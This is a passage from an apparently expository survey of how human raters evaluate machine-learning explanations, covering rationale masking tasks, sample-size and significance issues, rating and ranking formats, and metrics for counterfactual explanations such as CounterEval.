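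(Anyone who looks up these results should use the paper's detailed tables. Its bar chart of joint accuracy gives 0.58, 0.17 and 0.51 for CAR's counterfactual beer rationales, which are the aspect scores. The joint scores are 0.41, 0.13 and 0.43.)

### How much 100 judgements can show

For the appearance aspect, CAR's joint score is 0.59 and the 2016 system's is 0.54. Whether this difference is meaningful depends on the number of judgements behind each score, which is 100 because the researchers originally gave each item to a single worker.

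The standard error of a proportion p from n independent judgements is √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, which gives a range that would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. For CAR, the standard error is √(0.59 × 0.41/100) = 0.049, so the margin is about 0.10 and the range is 0.49 to 0.69. For the 2016 system, the range is 0.44 to 0.64.

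Overlapping ranges don't show whether a difference is due to chance, so it is better to test the difference directly. The difference here is 0.05, with a standard error of √(0.049² + 0.050²) = 0.070 and a margin of error of 0.14, so chance could easily produce it.

This calculation treats the two sets of judgements as independent. Both systems presumably worked on the same 100 reviews, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but it wouldn't help much. In the most favorable case, CAR succeeded on five reviews where the 2016 system failed, and the reverse never happened. If the systems were equally good, all five differences would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which still misses the conventional 5% threshold.

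The other two aspects give clearer results, in opposite directions. CAR is ahead by 0.18 on palate (2.6 standard errors) and behind by 0.15 on aroma (2.1 standard errors). Averaged over the six beer and hotel aspects, CAR scores 0.62 and the 2016 system 0.56, a difference of about two standard errors. The product reviews also favor CAR. The study as a whole gives moderate evidence that CAR's factual rationales are better, though almost none of that evidence comes from the appearance result.

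A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper complained about the small sample and asked how well the workers agreed. In response, the researchers repeated the test on the same reviews and got similar accuracies. For CAR's factual rationales on beers, agreement between the two rounds was 0.71 on sentiment and 0.58 on aspect. The repeat suggests that careless workers did not distort the results much, but judging a review a second time is less informative than judging a new one, because the choice of reviews also adds chance variation.

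To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.54 and 0.59 with independent samples, a researcher would need about 1,500 judgements per system. Few studies collect nearly that many. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) looked at 117 comparisons, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, in which people rated a new model and the best existing one on a scale. In 69% of them, the raters judged 100 items or fewer. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which only 23% of papers on text generation reported any analysis of statistical significance.

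Antognini and Faltings collected judgements on 5,000 items, but each figure rests on only 100 reviews because they divided the items among five aspects, five systems and two rationale lengths.

The simple margin of error also fails for extreme scores. If all 100 workers guess correctly, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives a range of 96% to 100% here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the simple formula for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also perform poorly. With a sample of 100, the simple formula is close enough for a score near 0.5, but the Wilson interval is safer for scores such as 0.96 or 0.08, both of which occur in the hotel results. Neither formula corrects for judgements that aren't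 independent, such as forty from one worker.

### Does the rule reward misleading people?

A counterfactual rationale gets credit when a worker comes away with the wrong idea of the review. This seems an odd thing to want from an explanation. MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Class-wise rationalization*, an article by the lab behind CAR, even reports that the system could "fool the subjects with counterfactual rationales" at a very high rate. (For the hotel reviews in question, the joint scores were 0.41, 0.36 and 0.08. The first two are well above the 0.167 expected by chance, but "very high" is generous.)

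The reply is that the worker's wrong guess is used only to measure whether the system found evidence for the opposite label. Such evidence is useful because somebody choosing a hotel wants to know the complaints in a favorable review. If the selected words are complaints, a person who sees only those words should think the review is negative. In actual use, the reader would not be misled, because they would see the reasons for both labels or the whole review with the words highlighted.

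I think this reply works only if the selected words mean the same thing in the review as they do on their own. The crowd score doesn't measure whether they do. Suppose one system selects "the room was damp" from a positive review and another selects "bad" from "not bad". Both systems succeed if the worker answers "negative", although only the first has selected a drawback that the review describes.

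Other evidence from the study suggests that CAR mostly found real drawbacks, at least in the product reviews. Chang and colleagues chose reviews that listed "pros:" and "cons:", and treated about the first 100 words after each heading as the reference for that side. In CAR's counterfactual rationales, 72% of the words for books and 76% for electronics fell inside the correct reference. This is not conclusive, because a word from the right list can still lose its meaning without the words around it. A more direct check would be to show workers the full review after they guess and ask whether the selected words still mean what they seemed to mean.

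The rule also assumes that each review contains evidence for the opposite answer. The lists of pros and cons guarantee this for the product reviews, but nothing guarantees it for the hotel reviews, where Chang and colleagues say that comments on cleanliness are often short and clearly one-sided. CAR's counterfactual rationales for cleanliness persuaded 62% of workers to choose the opposite sentiment, but only 13% named cleanliness as the aspect, and the joint score was 0.08. The system had mostly selected remarks about other aspects, so the sentiment result alone would wrongly suggest a modest success.

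If a guest only praises the cleaning, the best counterfactual rationale for cleanliness is empty. The scoring rule cannot reward an empty rationale, and a worker who sees only black squares has to guess. Evaluators should therefore identify beforehand which texts contain evidence for both labels, and score the system on the remaining texts by whether it selects nothing.

### Which label to score against

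Researchers can compare a worker's guess with three labels: the true label, the model's prediction, and the label the rationale supports. When a correct model explains its own answer, all three are the same, so the choice of label doesn't affect the score. They differ when the model is wrong or when the system selects a rationale for the opposite label. Suppose a film review is negative, the model labels it positive, and the system selects words that support "negative". A worker who answers "negative" agrees with the true label and the label the rationale supports, but not with the model's prediction.

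Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, use two of these comparisons in separate tasks. In the first, workers see only the words that count most toward the model's answer and guess the class of the text. The researchers compare this guess with the model's prediction. If the model has mistaken a physics abstract for a mathematics one, the explanation gets credit when the worker also answers "mathematics". A match scores 1 if the worker is confident and 0.5 if not, a mismatch scores −1 or −0.5, and "no preference" scores 0. They include the model's mistakes because a convincing explanation of a wrong answer can show developers what to fix.

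The other task uses texts on which the model had low confidence. Workers guess the class from the evidence for the predicted class, the evidence for the other classes, and the model's probabilities, without seeing the text. The researchers compare the guess with the actual class, because the explanation is meant to help a person decide correctly when the model is unsure. An explanation that faithfully presents a wrong prediction would do well in the first task but badly in this one.

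The label used to score explanations can greatly change the result. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied LLM judges, which are large language models that compare two answers and pick the better one or call a tie. People read a judge's written explanation, without the two answers, and said which verdict it supported. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, readers recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human label from 2%. These explanations conveyed the judge's opinion well but rarely led readers to the right answer, so a single percentage can't be interpreted unless the report says which label it refers to.

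Another weakness of agreement with the true label is that a prediction can be right without support in the text. *EviDial* (2026), which examines predictions of depression from dialogue, finds that many match the correct label even though the dialogue doesn't contain enough evidence for them. Masked-text tasks partly avoid this problem because the worker sees only the unmasked text, but workers can still reach the right answer from general knowledge.

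Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, measured how large that effect can be. For each possible answer to a reading-comprehension question, a system selected one sentence from the passage to support it, and workers chose an answer after reading only that sentence. Like Chang and colleagues, the researchers scored workers' choices against the answer being argued for. They used 100 questions from each of two sets of exams, with five workers for every combination of question and supported answer. They avoided questions with only one defensible answer because, in preliminary tests on such questions, their systems could argue only for the right answer.

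Workers who saw no sentence chose the right answer 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance among four options, and any particular wrong answer 15.8% of the time. They could evidently tell a good deal from the question and the options. With a sentence from the best system, 74.6% chose the supported answer when it was right and 31.1% when it was wrong. Compared with showing no sentence, these are gains of 22 and 15 points. The difference between the gains is much smaller than the difference between the raw scores, which make the system look more than twice as good at supporting right answers.

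In the other set of exams, 24.5% of workers picked the wrong answer when shown a sentence that a simple word-matching system had chosen for it, compared with 28.4% when shown no sentence. The score counts the 24.5% as persuaded, even though the sentences, if anything, made workers less likely to pick those answers.

Chang and colleagues did not test randomly chosen words, and that comparison would probably make their results for counterfactual rationales look better. Random words from a positive review usually sound positive. In the film study by Jain and colleagues, workers recovered the true sentiment from scattered random words 65% of the time, so those words would have scored 35% under the counterfactual rule. If book reviews are similar, CAR's 68% should be compared with a baseline nearer 35% than 50%.

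## Asking workers whether an explanation supports the answer

Masked-text tasks work better for rationales than for written explanations. Removing a rationale leaves the rest of the input to show workers, but a written explanation has no such complement. Many written explanations also name the answer, so workers can guess the label even when the explanation is poor. Researchers therefore more often show workers the input, answer and explanation together and ask for an opinion. That opinion measures plausibility in every format below, from a yes or no to a ranking on five criteria. The formats differ in what workers can express and in how much of it researchers lose when they combine the answers.

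### Yes or no

Narang and colleagues asked workers only whether the explanation supports the label, since many of them were not language experts. They sent out the examples in batches of ten, each with an attention check (a question with a known answer). If a worker failed the check or skipped a question, they discarded that worker's ratings for the batch and had someone else rate it. The table shows the share of explanations that a majority of workers approved, for both each dataset's reference explanations and the larger model's explanations.

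| Dataset | Kind of explanation | References | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | Written | 78% | 90% |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | Written | 16% | 30% |
| Film reviews | Rationales | 99% | 94% |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | Rationales | 51% | 50% |

A yes-or-no question is easy to understand, and so is its result. But an explanation that barely supports the answer counts as much as an excellent one. On the film reviews, workers answer "yes" for almost every explanation, so the question can hardly separate a good system from a better one.

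Because workers saw rationales one passage at a time, the score also doesn't penalize omissions. One review of a Sylvester Stallone film complains of "a totally dull story", "a sappy script" and "stupid and unlikable characters". If a model highlights only the sappy script, workers will agree that the passage supports "negative", and the model will get full marks despite missing the other two complaints. The approval rate is therefore similar to precision, and the task has no equivalent of recall. A developer could raise the score by making the model highlight only its highest-confidence passage.

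Showing passages one at a time can also make good evidence look bad. MultiRC questions often depend on several sentences, and workers approved only 51% of the passages people had marked as references. Poor references could explain this, but so could the way the passages were shown. If an answer follows from two sentences together, a worker who sees only one of them highlighted may reasonably say that it doesn't support the answer. Researchers could avoid both problems by highlighting all the passages at once and asking whether anything important is missing.

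### How much the explanation adds

An explanation can support an answer just by repeating it. For example, if the question is where to keep personal mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the explanation might be "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, call such explanations vacuous and propose an automatic measure that scores them low. To check the measure, they asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge explanations for 230 commonsense questions. Workers first said whether the explanation justifies the answer. Those who said yes then rated the amount of information it adds beyond the question and answer as none (0), little (1), some (2) or enough (3).

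*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same two questions to check a different automatic measure. Four language models each wrote explanations for 229 true-or-false questions that require combining several facts. A "no" to the first question counted as −1, so the scale runs from −1 to 3. The researchers averaged three workers' scores for each explanation, then averaged across each model's explanations. GPT-4 scored 2.69, GPT-3.5 2.32, Llama2-7B 1.16 and Flan-T5 Large 0.39.

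The second question separates informative explanations from vacuous ones, which a yes-or-no question alone can't do. But averaging the answers to both questions on one scale can hide disagreement about whether the explanation justifies the answer. If three workers answer "no" (−1), "some" (2) and "little" (1), the mean is 0.67, which looks like mild agreement that the explanation adds a little, even though one worker thought it didn't justify the answer at all. Answers of "little", "little" and "none" (0) give the same mean, although all three workers accept the explanation.

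Chen and colleagues instead take a majority vote on the first question. The explanation scores −1 if most workers said no, and otherwise its score is the average of the amounts. If two workers say "no" and the third says "enough", this rule gives −1, while the rule of Jiang and colleagues gives 0.33. When the answers are "no", "some" and "little", Chen and colleagues don't specify how to treat the "no". Dropping it gives 1.5, and counting it as −1 gives 0.67. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even though the workers answered almost identical questions.

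The same ambiguity affects a model's average. Flan-T5 Large could have reached 0.39 because nearly all its explanations support the answer but add next to nothing, or because workers said "no" 65% of the time and "enough" the other 35%. A developer would respond very differently to these two results. Reporting the share of "no" answers, and separately the mean amount among the rest, would distinguish them and require no new data.

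The instructions also affect what the score means. Both studies told workers to ignore whether the answer was wrong, so that a model's mistakes wouldn't lower the rating of its explanations. This works well for most items, but it penalizes a model for disputing the answer. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had to explain why the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox (the wall is longer than the distance between Los Angeles and Chicago). Instead, it generated a statement that it could not explain the answer because the answer "is not accurate". The dataset's answer was "true", so the objection deserved a bad rating. But it would have got the same rating if the answer had been wrong, when objecting would have been the best response.

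For the first question, workers had to say whether the explanation "justifies" the answer, but Chen and colleagues defined support in their instructions as describing something related to the answer. An explanation can therefore pass by being on topic, even if it gives no reason for the answer. Jiang and colleagues kept that definition and added that reading the explanation should increase the worker's belief in the answer, which is closer to what most people mean by support.

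A rating of how much information an explanation gives does not necessarily measure its quality. Chen and colleagues reused an older set of ratings for 250 explanations by GPT-3, in which workers had chosen between "not enough", "enough" and "too much" information. To compare the ratings with their automatic measure, they recoded them as 0, 1 and 2, which gives "too much" the highest score even though "enough" is the best answer. This coding works for measuring quantity, but treating the average as a measure of quality would reward long-winded explanations. A scale that ends at "enough" avoids this problem, but gives workers no way to report padding.

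Researchers usually justify an automatic measure by showing that it agrees with ratings like these, but the two papers show that little of this agreement carries over to new data. In Chen and colleagues' study, REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as the workers did. On Jiang and colleagues' questions, REV's scores for individual explanations had a correlation of 0.05 with the workers' ratings, compared with 0.36 for RORA.

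### Choosing between two explanations

Workers may interpret rating labels differently, so one may choose "some" where another would choose "little" for the same degree of support. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing workers two explanations of the same answer and asking which is better, so that each worker only has to be consistent within a single comparison.

*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compares two film-review classifiers to test whether a model gives better explanations after training on rationales that people have marked. Both classifiers give each sentence a weight and use the three sentences with the largest weights as the explanation. One learned its weights from human rationales, and the other learned them only from the labels of the reviews.

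Workers on Mechanical Turk saw two copies of a review, in random order, with a different model's sentences highlighted in each copy. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification, or answered "equal". The researchers ignored workers who failed a test question and required at least two of the remaining workers to agree. Three workers were enough for over 90% of the reviews, and a fourth broke the tie in the others. The comparison covered the 166 of 200 test reviews that both models classified correctly.

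Workers preferred the highlights from the model trained on human rationales for 43% of the reviews and those from the other model for 20%, and they judged the two equal for 36%. Excluding ties, they preferred the first model in about 72 comparisons and the other in 34, a split that would be very unlikely if the two were equally good.

The "equal" verdicts are harder to interpret because workers gave them both when the two explanations were equally good and when they were equally bad. The highlights in this third of the reviews could therefore be excellent or useless. Some ties were unavoidable, because the two models' three-sentence explanations had at least two sentences in common in 23% of the reviews. Splitting the option into "both good" and "both bad" would have been much more informative.

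Comparing two models also doesn't show whether either gives good explanations. Strout and colleagues recognized this after seeing the result, and compared the weaker model's explanations with three randomly chosen sentences. The model won in 57% of the reviews, lost in 16% and tied in 27%. It clearly did better than chance, but the random sentences were at least as good in 43% of the reviews.

Workers may also prefer explanations that are less useful to researchers. On the few reviews that both models got wrong, the model trained on human rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong classification. The other model more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one, which might have alerted a reader to the mistake. Workers were asked which highlights better supported the classification, so that question would have favored the first model here too. The sample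 was too small for a firm conclusion, and the study left misclassified reviews out of the workers' task, so it could not test which highlights workers would choose in these cases.

### Separate questions for separate qualities

A worker who prefers one explanation may like its wording, its logic or its usefulness in other cases. Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, asked about three such qualities separately. In their task, a sentence has a blank and two options for filling it. In one example, people can't get a bookcase through a door because either the door or the bookcase "was not narrow enough". The explanation is an if-then rule that uses X and Y in place of the options, which prevents it from simply repeating the answer.

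The three criteria are:

- Grammaticality: the rule is fluent and has correct syntax, ignoring typos.
- Supportiveness: with the two options in place of X and Y, the rule answers the question of why this label is right.
- Generalizability: the rule would also explain other sentences, with a different X and Y.

For the bookcase, GPT-3 wrote, "If X is not narrow enough, then Y can't get through." This is grammatical, but with the options filled in, it means that the door can't get through if the bookcase is too wide. In another sentence, a woman can afford a new car because of her well-paid job. GPT-3's rule was about affording a new car, and the human rule was about expensive purchases. Both support the answer, but the human rule applies more widely.

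Saha and colleagues compared rules written by crowd workers with rules written by GPT-3 on 100 easy and 100 hard sentences. A sentence was hard if a separate classifier kept giving the right answer a low probability during training. For each criterion, the majority of three raters decided whether one side won or the two tied. On easy sentences, people won 20 percentage points more often than GPT-3 on generalizability, while supportiveness was nearly equal. On hard sentences, people were ahead by 38 points on generalizability and 40 points on supportiveness. If raters had only been asked which rule was better, they would probably have favored people on both sets, and the results would not have shown that GPT-3 was far behind on supportiveness only on the hard sentences.

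The researchers found no such gap in grammaticality. But a small study can miss a real difference, so to show that GPT-3 was as grammatical as people, they also tested whether the gap was smaller than 10 points, and found that it was (p < 0.05). Few studies of explanations include this second test.

They also asked whether the human rules were acceptable in their own right. For hard sentences, only about two thirds were acceptably general. The human rules could therefore beat GPT-3's on these sentences even though about a third of them were not general enough. Strout and colleagues ran into the same limitation of comparisons.

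Raters agreed most about grammaticality and least about generalizability. This is unsurprising, because a rater has to imagine other sentences to judge whether a rule would cover them.

Workers can also judge several criteria with yes-or-no questions. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) used e-SNLI-style sentence pairs and asked workers whether each output's label was correct and whether its explanation was correct, was grammatical, and included the commonsense knowledge the question required. Workers could answer "no need" to the last question if the pair required no such knowledge.

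One sentence pair shows why separate answers can help. In the first sentence, a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by; in the second, he performs a mime act while angry people glare. All the models correctly labelled the pair a contradiction. One model's explanation was "Happy people are not angry people", which is fluent and true but ignores the man. Another's was "people can not be playing and angry at the same time", which is readable but false.

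The researchers collected 500 ratings on each question for seven models and for the reference explanations, all on the same 100 pairs. Surprisingly few differences were significant. No two of the eight sources differed significantly on grammar, commonsense, or how often workers called their labels correct. On explanations, one model, which combined several others, scored significantly higher than two of the simpler models, but no other pair differed significantly. The models' BLEU scores ranged from 18.8 to 29.0, yet the model with the highest score did not score significantly higher than any other model on any question.

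Schuff and colleagues call this an "alarming disconnect" between automatic scores and human ratings. The low correlations in the first section support this claim, but this result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The eight sources form 28 pairs, and correcting for that many comparisons leaves only large differences significant. The study shows that differences of this size are hard to detect with 500 ratings per source, not that workers found the explanations equally good.

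Surprisingly, workers called the reference labels correct less often than any model's labels, even though the reference labels are correct by definition. The difference was not significant. Some reference labels may be debatable, or seeing a poor explanation may have made workers less willing to accept the label. If the explanations did have this effect, the four questions were less independent than they seemed, and it would have been safer to ask about the label before showing the explanation.

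### Ranking three or more explanations

A worker who ranks three explanations makes three pairwise comparisons after reading the input only once. This is useful when the input is long, as in fact-checking.

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, used rankings to evaluate CLUE, a system that explains why a language model is unsure about a claim. CLUE finds phrases in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict, and tells the model to refer to them. A second version also steers the model's attention, the internal weights that determine which words it draws on, toward those phrases. The comparison was a plain prompt that asks for the same kind of explanation without supplying the phrases. (The study also forms a chapter of Sun's thesis.)

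Twelve people recruited on Prolific ranked 120 explanations, three for each of 40 claims. Each person saw ten of the claims, with two pieces of evidence, the model's verdict and its certainty. The explanations appeared in random order as A, B and C, so that nobody could tell which method had produced them. Participants ranked them on five criteria, and could give two explanations the same rank if they were almost identical:

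- Helpfulness: the explanation contains information that helps the reader check the claim.
- Coverage: it leaves out no important point.
- Non-redundancy: nothing in it is repeated or irrelevant.
- Consistency: nothing in it contradicts the claim and the evidence.
- Overall quality: the ranking when everything counts.

Twelve people with ten claims each give 120 rankings per criterion. In the table, a lower mean rank is better.

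| Criterion | First places won by the two CLUE versions | Mean rank, plain prompt | Mean rank, CLUE | Mean rank, CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 73% | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Coverage | 72% | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Non-redundancy | 76% | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Consistency | 72% | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Overall quality | 68% | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that CLUE came first about twice as often as the plain prompt, which is what we would expect if all three methods were equally good, because two of the three explanations in every ranking came from CLUE. CLUE would then take about 67% of first places, with a standard error of about four points over 120 rankings. Its actual share is at least two standard errors higher only for non-redundancy, at 76%, and is almost exactly 67% for overall quality.

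The mean ranks are a fairer summary because they report the two versions separately. The plain prompt has the worst mean rank on every criterion, but the five results are not independent, because the same twelve people ranked the same explanations each time. The largest gap between the plain prompt and either version is 0.22 of a rank. If people had ranked at random, a gap between two methods would have a standard error of about 0.13. The study therefore gives weak evidence that CLUE's explanations are better, and the paper's statement that participants "consistently preferred" them is too strong.

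The participants also barely agreed with one another, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the task. The workload supports this. The task took about 20 minutes and included two extra claims as attention checks, so participants had less than two minutes per claim to read all the material and produce five rankings. A researcher with the same budget might learn more by using two criteria and more claims.

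*Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) describes an earlier study with almost the same criteria and similarly low agreement. It attributes the low agreement to the use of rankings, because raters who differ by a single position count as disagreeing and some raters assign ties much more often than others.

Ties also affect the mean ranks. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), a repeat of the earlier study with raters who had experience of fact-checking tasks, instructs them to enter 1, 2, 1 if the first and third explanations are equally good and the second is worse. These ranks average 1.33, while a ranking without ties averages 2, so more ties make the explanations look better overall. In the 2021 study, the three mean ranks for coverage were 1.48, 1.68 and 1.89. All three are below 2 because the raters used many ties. The number of ties can also differ between criteria, so the plain prompt's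 mean ranks of 1.88 on consistency and 2.03 on helpfulness don't show that it did better on consistency.

Ranking explanations, like choosing between two, does not measure their absolute quality, because one explanation ranks first even when all of them are useless. Adding a yes-or-no question about the top explanation would show whether it is good enough to use.

### Which criteria need knowledge of the model

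A rater can judge grammaticality from the explanation alone, but also needs the input and the answer to judge support, added information and consistency. Judging generalizability and factual correctness requires knowledge of the world, which crowd workers usually have about bookcases but may lack about medical evidence. None of these criteria requires knowledge of the model. In the study by Saha and colleagues, GPT-3 received the correct answer along with the sentence, so its explanations did not even concern a decision it had made.

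Sun's thesis separates an explanation's plausibility from its utility, which is whether it helps people reach a goal, such as making more accurate decisions. A participant who ranks an explanation as most helpful is predicting its utility and may be wrong.

Coverage and non-redundancy can each be defined relative to the evidence or to what affected the model. Raters can check whether an explanation mentions the important points in the evidence, but not whether it mentions everything that affected the model. Suppose a model classifies the film review from the first section as negative because of the word "husband", and its explanation includes that reason. Raters would mark the word as irrelevant, although cutting it would remove the actual reason for the model's answer. The commonsense question of Schuff and colleagues has the same limit, because workers can see that an explanation mentions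 a piece of knowledge but not whether the model used it.

Sun and colleagues tested separately, without human raters, whether the explanations reflected the model's uncertainty. They inserted random words into the input and checked whether the explanations mentioned a word more often when it had changed the model's uncertainty more. For the model whose explanations people ranked, the correlations on the two datasets were −0.03 and −0.08 with the plain prompt, 0.01 and 0.09 with CLUE, and 0.03 and 0.10 with steering. All of these correlations are small, but steering had the highest on both datasets.

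From this they infer a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, because people ranked the version without steering slightly better for overall quality. The human evidence for that trade-off is very weak. Over all 120 rankings, the ranks for overall quality add up to 229 without steering and 231 with it, a difference of two rank positions. People ranked the steered version higher on helpfulness, coverage and non-redundancy.

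## Rating explanations that say what would have to change

A counterfactual explanation is often also advice, so raters can judge whether someone could act on it. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, give the example of a banking app that refuses a loan and tells the customer that the bank would have approved a smaller one of $10,000. This shows that the model's decision depended on the amount, and the customer can act on it by applying for a smaller loan.

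### What the automatic measures count

Software usually finds such explanations by searching for a changed version of the application, x′, that is close to the original, x, and gets a different answer from the model. Researchers then score the result with three measures:

- Validity is the share of explanations for which the model really does give the desired answer to x′. (This has nothing to do with the validity of a score.)
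- Sparsity is Σ 1(xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ), the number of features, such as age or income, that differ between x and x′. Lower is better.
- Proximity is Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, the total size of the changes. Lower is again better.

These three measures remain standard. *CEL* (2026), a library for comparing counterfactual methods, includes them all, and *FlowCF* (2026) uses them to test a new method, expressing sparsity as a fraction of the features.

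An explanation can be valid, change few features and stay close to the original application, yet still be useless to the customer. Suppose a 45-year-old asked for a $15,000 loan, and the model would approve the application if the customer were 42 or if the loan were $10,000. Both explanations are valid and change one feature. To compare years with dollars, researchers can divide each change by the feature's standard deviation. If that is 12 years for age and $8,000 for loans, the change in age is 0.25 standard deviations and the change in loan amount is 0.63. Proximity therefore favors the explanation based on age, which the customer can't change.

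*CEL* also measures plausibility, meaning how well x′ fits the distribution of the data. This doesn't rule out impossible changes either, since a 42-year-old applicant is as plausible as a 45-year-old one. Developers can forbid the software to change age, and many restrict it to features that people can change. But some possible changes are very hard. Warren and colleagues point out that a customer can ask for a smaller loan much more easily than they can repair a long-standing bad credit rating.

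The advice to become younger would still be useful to a regulator. If it is valid, it shows that the model treats people differently because of their age.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven automatic measures with people's ratings. They generated explanations for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is, and whether a patient has heart disease. On Prolific, 167 people rated 85 of these explanations, all valid, with about 24 raters each. Across the whole set, the correlations of sparsity and proximity with the average rating were between -0.1 and 0.1.

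The correlations differed between datasets, which the pooled figure does not show. For mushrooms, several measures, including sparsity and proximity, correlated negatively with the ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease, none was significant. Each dataset has only 25 or 30 explanations, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.5 but not much less.

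Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but the opposite may be true. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the published means seem to use the same direction, because understandability has the lowest mean. If the correlations do too, a negative correlation between sparsity and the ratings means people preferred more changes. Either way, the number of changes is a poor substitute for asking people to rate the explanations.

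### The eight questions in CounterEval

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) built CounterEval, a set of human ratings, and used it to train language models to predict such ratings. Respondents imagined themselves in a situation, read what would have to change, and rated the explanation on eight criteria.

One scenario describes a 31-year-old with a glucose level of 173, an insulin level of 160 and an increased risk of diabetes. To avoid the risk, this person would have to lower their glucose to 130 and raise their insulin to 181. Only two readings change, so the explanation is fairly sparse. But respondents also saw that normal insulin is between 16 and 166, so raising insulin to 181 would move a normal reading out of the normal range.

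The table lists the criteria in the order respondents saw them. The means are averages over the scenarios, and the last column gives the lowest and highest scenario averages.

| Criterion | What respondents judged | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The scenario effectively explains how to reach a different outcome | 3.02 | 1.40 to 5.21 |
| Feasibility | The suggested actions are practical and realistic | 3.27 | 1.34 to 5.11 |
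| Consistency | The parts of the explanation fit together and don't contradict each other | 3.69 | 1.77 to 5.43 |
| Completeness | The explanation is sufficient to explain how to achieve the outcome | 3.38 | 1.78 to 5.33 |
| Trust | The changes would bring about the desired outcome | 3.16 | 1.42 to 5.32 |
| Understandability | The respondent understood the phrasing | 4.82 | 3.92 to 5.58 |
| Fairness | The explanation is unbiased between groups and uses no sensitive features | 3.89 | 1.61 to 5.42 |
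| Complexity | The level of detail is right | −0.26 | −1.03 to 0.84 |

Seven of the criteria use a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is best. Complexity runs from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with the ideal at 0. On a scale from 1 to 6, a low score for complexity could mean either problem, and a developer wouldn't know whether to add detail or cut it. The mean complexity score was −0.26, so the explanations were slightly too simple on average. But a mean near 0 doesn't show that each explanation was near the ideal, since one at −2 and another at 2 also average to 0.

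The fairness criterion needs care because it penalizes an explanation for mentioning a sensitive feature, even if the model used that feature. An accurate explanation of a model that discriminates by age would therefore score worse than one that left age out.

To rate trust, respondents judge whether the changes would bring about the outcome, which could mean the model's answer or the person's actual health. Lowering the glucose reading may change a model's prediction without making anyone healthier. Researchers can check the model's answer by running it on x′, so respondents' beliefs mainly show how convincing the advice is.

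### What the scores describe

Domnich and colleagues tried the questionnaire on 15 volunteers and renamed two criteria that were hard to understand ("coherency" became "consistency" and "bias" became "fairness"). They then recruited 206 people on Prolific, who each rated all 30 scenarios, taking 42 minutes on average. Each person gave 240 ratings, so they spent about ten seconds on each, including reading the scenario.

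The researchers removed ten respondents after looking at response times, a hidden attention check, unusual or repetitive patterns of answers, very low average ratings for understandability, and three questions with answers that a careful person would be unlikely to give. In one of these questions, an explanation recommended changing one's place of birth, and the researchers flagged anyone who called that feasible. Nearly all of the ten had failed at least three checks. The hidden attention check alone would have caught only four of them, but all ten had given a suspicious answer to at least one of the three questions.

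The mean scores don't measure how good any algorithm is. The scenarios came from the output of counterfactual algorithms on common datasets, but the researchers altered some of them to vary their quality. Some explanations changed a person's age or lowered their education. Others required a pay rise of €1,000 or of €10,000, or moved hours of study and average grades in conflicting directions. Mean feasibility would have been lower if more of the explanations had changed age or lowered education. Testing an algorithm would require a random sample of its unaltered output.

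The researchers made every scenario as easy to read as they could, so the high mean for understandability is not an achievement. The averages for individual scenarios vary much less on understandability than on the other six criteria rated from 1 to 6.

### One impression or several qualities

Ratings for every pair of criteria except complexity and fairness have a statistically significant correlation, which makes 27 of the 28 pairs. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) reports a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could account for the correlations. Trust, feasibility, consistency, fairness and completeness depended strongly on the first factor, with loadings between 0.63 and 0.79 out of a maximum of 1. Understandability had a loading of 0.37 and complexity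 only 0.03.

The researchers infer that people form a general view of an explanation, which then influences how they rate it on each criterion. Psychologists call this a halo effect. The questionnaire may have encouraged it because only the scenarios were in random order, and respondents always gave their overall verdict before rating the other seven qualities.

But an explanation may be good or bad in several ways at once. Advice to become younger is infeasible, unfair and hard to believe in, so an attentive person who judged each criterion separately would still give it three low scores. The correlations also partly reflect which faults the researchers combined when they chose the scenarios. Some respondents rated everything generously and others rated everything harshly, which creates correlations in the pooled ratings even if nobody's judgment on one criterion influences their judgment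 on the next.

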